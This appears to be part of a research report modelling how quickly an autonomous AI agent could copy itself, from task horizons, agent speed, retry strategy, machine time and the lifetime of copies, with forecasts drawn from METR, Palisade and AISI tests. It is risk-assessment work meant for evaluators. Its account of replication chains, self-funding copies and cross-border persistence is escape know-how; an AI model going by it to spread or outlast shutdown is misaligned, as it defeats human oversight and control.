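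## How rising horizons change replication time

A new model with twice the task horizon of the last one usually won't replicate in half the time, because a longer horizon raises an agent's chance of success but doesn't make it work faster or shorten file transfers. In the example chain, an agent at four times human speed needs 2 hours of work and 1 hour of machine time even if it never fails, so its replication time can't fall below 3 hours, however long its horizon is.

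The table gives replication times in clock hours. The agent notices failures only at the end of the chain or step, and the machine time occurs once:

| Horizon | Average attempts at the chain | Restart the chain | Repeat only the failed step | Restart the chain, logistic curve (slope 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 | 33 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 9 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
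| 16 hours | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 32 hours | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

All columns except the last assume a constant hazard, and the column of attempts applies only to restarting the whole chain.

### Why the curve falls steeply and then flattens

Under a constant hazard, the average number of attempts is 2^(L/h), where L is the length of the chain and h is the horizon. Doubling h halves the exponent, so the number of attempts falls to its square root. For an 8-hour chain, raising the horizon from 2 hours to 4 cuts the average from 16 attempts to 4, while raising it from 16 hours to 32 cuts the average only from about 1.4 to 1.2.

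The amount of work halves exactly only when the horizon rises from half the chain's length to its full length, here from 4 hours to 8. The replication time then falls from 9 hours to 5, rather than to 4.5, because the machine time stays the same. Once the horizon is well beyond the chain's length, each doubling roughly halves the time above the 3-hour floor, which is 50 minutes at a 16-hour horizon and 23 minutes at 32 hours.

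An agent that learned to check its work after each step and repeat only failed steps would gain as much as it would from quadrupling its horizon, or two doublings, because each step is a quarter of the chain. Under the logistic curve, replication time falls much more gradually as horizons rise, because the curve predicts more successes on tasks far beyond the horizon.

Palisade Research's tests suggest that replication time can fall steeply in practice. Success rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. If every attempt took 45 minutes, the average replication time would have fallen from 13.5 hours to 56 minutes, a factor of 14.5. The horizon rose only about sevenfold between the two models, from 101 minutes to 12 hours. Further gains in reliability could save at most another 11 minutes.

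The constant-hazard model fits these results only partly. Opus 4's success rate implies that the task would take a human about 7 hours. For a task of that length, the constant-hazard model predicts a 67% success rate for Opus 4.6, not far from the measured 81%. But it also predicts 40% for Opus 4.5, which succeeded in only 16% of its runs. An AI model's horizon can rise for some time before the model gets past the particular obstacle that stops it from replicating.

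An agent with a 12-hour horizon on every step already has most of the reduction in replication time that longer horizons can provide. If it restarts the whole chain after any failure, it takes 4.2 hours on average to replicate, compared with 3.3 hours at a 40-hour horizon. At a 16-hour horizon, doubling the horizon cuts replication time by 12%, while doubling the agent's speed cuts it by 37%.

### How fast horizons have grown

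To put dates on the curve, one needs the doubling time of task horizons. METR's January 2026 table gives three, depending on which models the trend includes. The intervals are 95% intervals, where METR reports them:

| Models included | Original suite, 170 tasks | January 2026 suite, 228 tasks | Time to go from 2 to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 26 months |
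| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 12 months |

The last column uses the January suite. If task horizons double every 89 days, an agent that restarts the whole chain would go from 33 hours per replication to 5 in six months. If they double every 196 days, this would take 13 months. In both cases, the next two doublings would take as long as the first two but save only 1.6 hours.

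The trends differ partly because progress was faster after 2023 and partly because METR changed its tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It kept the old estimates for the years before 2023, so the 196-day trend combines results from both suites.

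The growth rate also depends on the range of task lengths over which it is measured. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes the easier range below 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified. That doesn't explain all of the recent speed, because the leading horizon also doubled about every 113 days in the harder range, rising from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November.

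Later figures are mostly close to four months. Dror Poleg's website, which charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. After METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report by The Information that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. These figures are second-hand. The new suite also has different tasks, so the rise to a work week may again combine better models with a changed scale.

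### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025, METR projected that OpenAI's models would have a task horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

The bound seems to have held for OpenAI's models. Akimov, in the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, gives GPT-5.2 a horizon of 394 minutes (about 6.6 hours) before METR's March correction. Even the later GPT-5.6 Sol was below the bound on METR's strict count, although its interval extends well above the bound.

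An upper bound can hold even if the central forecast is poor. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. At the three doubling times in METR's January table, that would have grown to 4.6, 6.0 and 8.7 hours in five months. GPT-5.2 came out within a month with a horizon of 6.6 hours, already above the middle projection but below the highest. However, METR measured it on the new suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the new suite would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by the same proportion, the change of suite accounts for about half of the apparent growth.

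The bound was a worse guide to the whole industry, since Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. But the change of task suite also affects this comparison. Raising the bound by the 11% to 55% that METR found for recent models would put it at about 15 to 21 hours, so Mythos Preview may not have exceeded it. A forecast of when the first agent could replicate should be based on the leading model from any developer, since a bound for one company can hold while another company's model passes it.

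In January 2026, Cotra predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. A horizon of one work week in November would be around her 80th percentile, though the same caution about the new suite applies.

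Extrapolating from the two latest models produced a larger error in the other direction. Akimov compared GPT-5.2 with METR's original figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and got a doubling time of 49 days. His accelerating trend, with a current doubling time of about 77 days, predicted horizons above 60 hours by July. METR later corrected the Opus figure to 12 hours, and the horizon reported in November was still only about a work week. One or two new models are not enough to establish a new growth rate, especially with intervals this wide.

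### Why growth might slow

AI companies have rapidly increased the amount of computing power they use, and they may not be able to keep doing so. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen to horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by using compute for experiments. Less compute growth therefore slows both sources of progress:

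future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If compute grew half as fast, a 7-month horizon doubling time would become 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer horizons because models reach the shorter ones before the slowdown.

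The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and not on research labour, which rules out a scenario in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute. In a version of the model that includes human labour, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

Horizons rose with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

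Horizons have since grown faster than the model initially assumed. Doubling every 7 months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give a horizon of under 10 hours by November 2026, far below the reported work week. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster growth since 2024 came without faster growth in compute, which suggests that horizons depend less on compute than the model assumes. It still expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because it attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for successful attempts. Companies could scale this up quickly while it used little of their compute, but not once it takes up a large share. The reported 3.6-month doubling time does not yet show this slowdown.

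For the 8-hour example chain, a delay in reaching one-month horizons would hardly matter. Increasing the horizon from 40 hours to a month of working time, about 167 hours, would save only 14 minutes per replication. The delay would matter much more for a chain that takes a person weeks, or one where opposition greatly reduces the agent's effective horizon.

### Why growth might speed up

AI systems could instead speed up the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), examines this using internal company data. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though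 it considered that share very uncertain, and it was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. How clear the acceleration looks also depends heavily on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, while unreleased internal models make the acceleration clear. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

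METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index. If that applied directly to horizons, the 89-day doubling time would fall to about 47 days. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is more than twice as long, but it may be measured over too long a period to show a recent change. It also describes public models, so it doesn't rule out faster progress inside a company.

Faster-than-exponential growth means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling took 110 days and each later one took 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings would take about two years, instead of three at a constant 110 days, and the calculated horizon would become infinite after 1,100 days. METR compared a hyperbolic curve of this kind with an exponential one for models released up to March 2025, and describes the exponential as a much better fit on its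 results page. That comparison can't show whether growth changed afterwards.

### Benchmark growth and growth on replication steps

Horizons may grow more slowly on some replication steps than on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Being easy to check makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Deploying a model resembles work in these fields more than persuading a supplier to open an account does.

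One lagging step can determine how long the whole chain takes. Suppose the agent became perfect at the other three steps but its horizon for gaining resources stayed at 3 hours. Replication would still take 4.2 hours if the agent restarted the chain after each failure. If that horizon stayed at 18 minutes, the low value used earlier for visual interfaces, replication would take about 204 hours with restarts, or 53 hours if the agent repeated only the failed step.

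OpenAI's internal tasks give some idea of how fast horizons grow on real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. For a step in the shorter range, this rise would halve the average number of tries. The earlier two-point fit gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% values lie far outside the measured range, but their slower growth is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. An agent could therefore get better at long steps while still failing often on short ones.

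### Other trends a forecast needs

Agent speed changes separately from task horizons. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of professional projects while generating 22% fewer output tokens. If generating text takes 80% of an agent's running time, that reduction in tokens would shorten its runs by about 18%. At a 32-hour horizon, the example's replication time would fall from 3.4 hours to just under 3, a larger drop than any further increase in the horizon could produce.

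Larger models can offset such gains. If a new model had twice the horizon but also twice the file size, and connections were no faster, the machine time in the example could rise from 1 hour to 2. Doubling the horizon from 16 hours to 32 would then increase replication time from 3.8 hours to 4.4. A forecast therefore needs the ratio of model size to bandwidth, based on the model the agent copies, which may be smaller than the one it runs on.

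For agents that pay their own running costs, those costs can matter more than either. OpenAI also cut Astra's standard token prices by 20%. In the earlier savings example, a copy earns $12 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run. If the whole running cost fell by 20% and earnings stayed the same, the saving time would drop from 35 days to 14. But competition between agents could reduce earnings.

Defences can lengthen the steps. Suppose suppliers and defenders respond to better agents by making every step twice as long each time the horizon doubles. An agent with an 8-hour horizon and an 8-hour chain has a 50% chance of success and needs 5 hours per replication if it restarts after each failure. With a 16-hour horizon and a 16-hour chain, it still has a 50% chance but needs 9 hours.

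## A complete estimate and its range of error

The example chain used one value for each input, and its replication time came out between 3.4 and 12 hours. With a range for each input, the result can be anything from under an hour to more than five years. The values below are illustrative and don't describe any particular agent:

| Input | Favourable to the agent | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
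| Chain length (human hours) | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 50% horizon (human hours) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent speed (times human speed) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Machine time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average life of a copy | 10 days | 2 days | 6 hours |

The first four inputs determine the replication time:

replication time = (chain length / agent speed) × average tries + machine time

If the hazard of failure is constant, an agent that restarts the whole chain after a failure needs an average of 2^(chain length / horizon) tries to complete it. An agent that repeats only the failed step needs an average of 2^(step length / horizon) tries per step. We assume that each step would take a human 2 hours, that the agent notices a failure at the end of the chain or step, and that the machine time occurs once.

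### Two contrasting cases

In the favourable case, an agent that restarts the chain needs 2^(4/8), or 1.41, attempts on average:

(4/8) × 1.41 + 0.25 = 0.96 hours

That is close to the 56 minutes that Palisade's tests suggest for Opus 4.6 against weak targets. Repeating single steps would save only about 7 minutes.

In the unfavourable case, each 2-hour step is as long as the agent's horizon, so it takes two tries on average. If the agent can repeat steps separately, the total is:

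(24/2) × 2 + 10 = 34 hours

If it has to restart the whole chain, it needs 2^(24/2), or 4,096, attempts:

(24/2) × 4,096 + 10 = 49,162 hours, or 5.6 years

On this chain, the retry rule affects replication time more than any other input. An agent that restarts the chain after a failure would still need 1.4 years if it worked four times faster. If its horizon were quadrupled to 8 hours instead, it would need 106 hours, still three times as long as an agent with a 2-hour horizon that repeats only the failed step.

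The 5.6-year estimate also depends on the success formula. If the chain is treated as one task on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.82, the agent succeeds on 12% of attempts and needs under five days. The 34-hour figure is the same under either formula, because both give a 50% chance of success on a task as long as the horizon. The mostly geometric decay in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* supports the longer estimate, and an agent that fails abruptly beyond a critical length might never complete the chain in one go.

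In a population model, a replication time of 5.6 years effectively means that the agent doesn't replicate. Even if copies lasted 10 days on average, only about one in 200 would replicate before disappearing.

### A simulation small enough to check by hand

Most real cases fall between these extremes. One way to explore them is to try every combination of the three values of each input, treating the values as equally likely. Horizon and speed move together here, so there are three agents: a weak one (2-hour horizon, speed 2), a middle one (4-hour horizon, speed 4) and a strong one (8-hour horizon, speed 8). Three agents, three chain lengths, three machine times and three average lives give 81 combinations for each retry rule.

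With one copy per success and failed attempts already counted in the replication time, the growth equation becomes:

growth rate = 1 / replication time − 1 / average life

With every input at its middle value, an agent that restarts the chain takes 9 hours to replicate. Its population grows at a rate of 1/9 − 1/48, or 0.090, per hour and doubles in 7.7 hours.

| Result | Restart the chain | Repeat only the failed step |
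|---|---|---|
| Median replication time | 18 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Middle half of replication times | 8.3 to 74 hours | 3.1 to 13.6 hours |
| Full range of replication times | 57 minutes to 5.6 years | 51 minutes to 34 hours |
| Doubling time at the median growth rate | 36 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Combinations in which the population shrinks | 36 of 81 (44%) | 15 of 81 (19%) |

When the agent repeats single steps, the population shrinks only if copies last 6 hours on average. When it restarts the chain, the weak and middle agents can't sustain a population on the 24-hour chain even if copies last 10 days.

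The 44% comes from treating the three values as equally likely, so it doesn't mean that a real population would have a 44% chance of shrinking. Someone who considered a 6-hour life implausible would get a much lower figure.

### Drawing from continuous ranges

A computer can do the same with continuous ranges and thousands of random draws:

1. Choose a low and a high value for each input that should contain 90% of the draws.
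2. For each input, draw a random number z from the standard normal distribution and calculate √(low × high) × e^(σz), where σ = ln(high/low) / 3.29. For a horizon of 2 to 8 hours, the centre is 4 hours and σ is 0.42.
3. Link related inputs. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, use z₁ for the first and ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂ for the second, where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws.
4. Calculate the replication time and growth rate for each draw.
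5. Report the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of draws with negative growth.

Horizon and speed are probably positively correlated, since newer models often improve on both. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use benchmark at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The correlation is far from perfect, however, since Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Sol at rebuilding programs but took about three times as long. A third of the 81 combinations have both the best horizon and the best speed, compared with the ninth that would if the two inputs varied independently.

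Errors that several steps share also matter. Suppose an agent's horizon is equally likely to be 2 hours or 8 hours, and the chain has four 2-hour steps. If the horizon is the same for every step, the chance of completing the chain is 6% or 50%, which averages 28%. Drawing a separate horizon for each step would lower the average to 20% and put most draws between 6% and 50%, so the simulation would look more precise than it should.

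*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers drew all the inputs from one expert's estimates at a time and pooled the results afterwards, so that an optimist's estimates weren't mixed with a pessimist's.

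The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. For replication, chain length and waiting time probably need wider ranges than a success rate does. Murray and colleagues also had language models answer in place of the experts. The models gave narrower ranges than people did, especially for more capable AI, so ranges taken from a model would probably understate the uncertainty. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the same advice applies to a replication time estimated from guessed ranges.

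### Why averages mislead

Suppose the replication time is either 2 hours or 50 hours, with equal probability, and no copies disappear. The average replication time is 26 hours, which gives a growth rate of 0.038 per hour and a doubling time of 18 hours. But the population grows at either 0.5 or 0.02 per hour. The average of those rates is 0.26 per hour, almost seven times higher, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 hours.

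The gap arises because growth depends on the inverse of replication time. Increasing replication time from 50 hours to 100 hardly changes growth but adds a lot to the average replication time. The uncertainty here is about a value that all copies share, whereas the spread discussed earlier was between copies in the same population.

Averaging replication times and loss rates before calculating growth can cause a large error. Across the 81 combinations for an agent that restarts the chain, the average replication time is about 5,500 hours, almost entirely because of the weak agent on the 24-hour chain. Combining this with the average loss rate gives a population that halves every 11 hours. Calculating growth separately for each combination and then averaging gives a population that doubles every 7.6 hours.

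Even the average growth rate isn't a good summary, because a few very fast combinations pull it up. The median growth rate implies a doubling time of 36 hours. Averaging population sizes would be even worse. In the example with two replication times, one copy would become about 163,000 after a day in the fast case and 1.6 in the slow case, so the average would be about 81,000, which isn't close to either.

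With continuous ranges, the average replication time may be infinite. Asmussen and colleagues prove that if task lengths have no upper limit, the total time with restarts always has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely long times are more common than in an exponential distribution. The recipe's distribution has no upper limit, and it makes the average infinite for an agent that restarts the chain under a constant hazard. A simulation would still produce an average, but it would jump with each new extreme draw. The median and percentiles don't have this problem.

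A heavy tail also means that the share of unfinished chains falls slowly as the time allowed increases. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed chain lengths, each doubling of that time would eventually cut the share by only about 39%.

### Which inputs matter most

One can rank the inputs by how much the replication time changes when each moves from its favourable to its unfavourable value while the others stay at their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the replication time is 9 hours with restarts and 3.8 hours with single-step retries.

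| Input | Restart the chain | Repeat only the failed step |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length | 3 to 385 hours | 2.4 to 9.5 hours |
| Horizon | 5 to 33 hours | 3.4 to 5 hours |
| Agent speed | 5 to 17 hours | 2.4 to 6.7 hours |
| Machine time | 8.3 to 18 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 hours |

For an agent that restarts the chain, chain length matters most and machine time matters least. For an agent that repeats single steps, machine time matters most, slightly more than chain length, and the task horizon matters least. The task horizon may therefore be the least important of the four quantities, even though evaluators have worked hardest to measure it.

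This ranking depends on the ranges. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is probably too large to use here, but applying it to a 12-hour horizon would cut the horizon to 22 minutes, and the agent would need about 92 hours even with single-step retries. The horizon would then matter more than anything else in the table.

The average life of a copy affects growth but not replication time. With single-step retries and the other inputs at their middle values, shortening it from 10 days to 6 hours lengthens the doubling time from 2.7 hours to 7.3 hours. With restarts, the same change makes the number of copies shrink instead of grow.

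The most useful measurements follow from this:

- **Retry rule:** Read the records of failed attempts to see whether the agent noticed the failure, how long that took, and whether it kept the finished steps.
- **Chain length:** Time skilled newcomers on laboratory versions of the longest steps.
- **Machine time:** Transfer and start the actual model on the kind of connection and hardware the agent would use. This is probably the easiest input to measure.
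- **Agent speed:** Record clock times for successes and failures with the same model and software. OpenAI reports that Astra with updated agent software completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol did with the existing software, so an old speed may no longer apply.
- **Horizon:** Test the agent on longer tasks, and on tasks that resemble the steps. More runs on the old suite would help less, because METR finds that its results depend increasingly on how one analyses them.
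- **Loss rate:** Study how long comparable intrusions and fraudulent accounts last. The Decoder reports that agents in Palisade's experiment crossed borders as easily as they moved within a region, which could make shutting them down legally difficult. Records from a single company or country may therefore overstate how fast copies disappear.

For short steps, the slope can matter as much as the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon about tenfold. Measuring success directly on the short steps would avoid this problem.

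Testing the complete chain would be better still, because the measured success rate could replace the one inferred from chain length and horizon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such a test, called Recursive Replication, which checks whether an agent can deploy copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same task.

Even a few runs can narrow an estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how to use Bayesian statistics to combine an expert's judgement with limited test results. Suppose an evaluator expects a 25% success rate but is about as unsure as someone who had seen two successes in eight runs. The 90% range would be roughly 5% to 52%. If the agent then succeeded in 6 of 10 real runs, the combined estimate would be 8 successes in 18, or 44%, with a range of 26% to 63%. At 3 hours per attempt, the estimated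 replication time would fall from 12 hours to about 7.

A ranking can't show how much an input matters if the model leaves it out, as it does money. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 an hour. At that cost, even the copy that earned $30 an hour in the earlier savings example could never pay for another. Copies of a smaller open-weight model might cost much less, but the estimate needs a separate range for the costs of an agent that pays to run.

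### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Does a finished copy have to be able to replicate, or does it only have to start?
2. Do the human hours and the horizon refer to the same kind of worker?
3. Which retry rule does the estimate assume, and has anyone observed the agent following it?
4. If the chain is longer than the horizon, how much does the answer change with a different success curve?
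5. Does each failed attempt, wait and lost copy count exactly once?
6. Do the copies use the same model, software and hardware as the agent whose success rate and speed went into the estimate?
7. Do inputs with a common source of error vary together?
8. Does the author calculate growth for each draw and report a median, a range and the share of draws that shrink?
9. Which single input, within its plausible range, would turn growth into decline?
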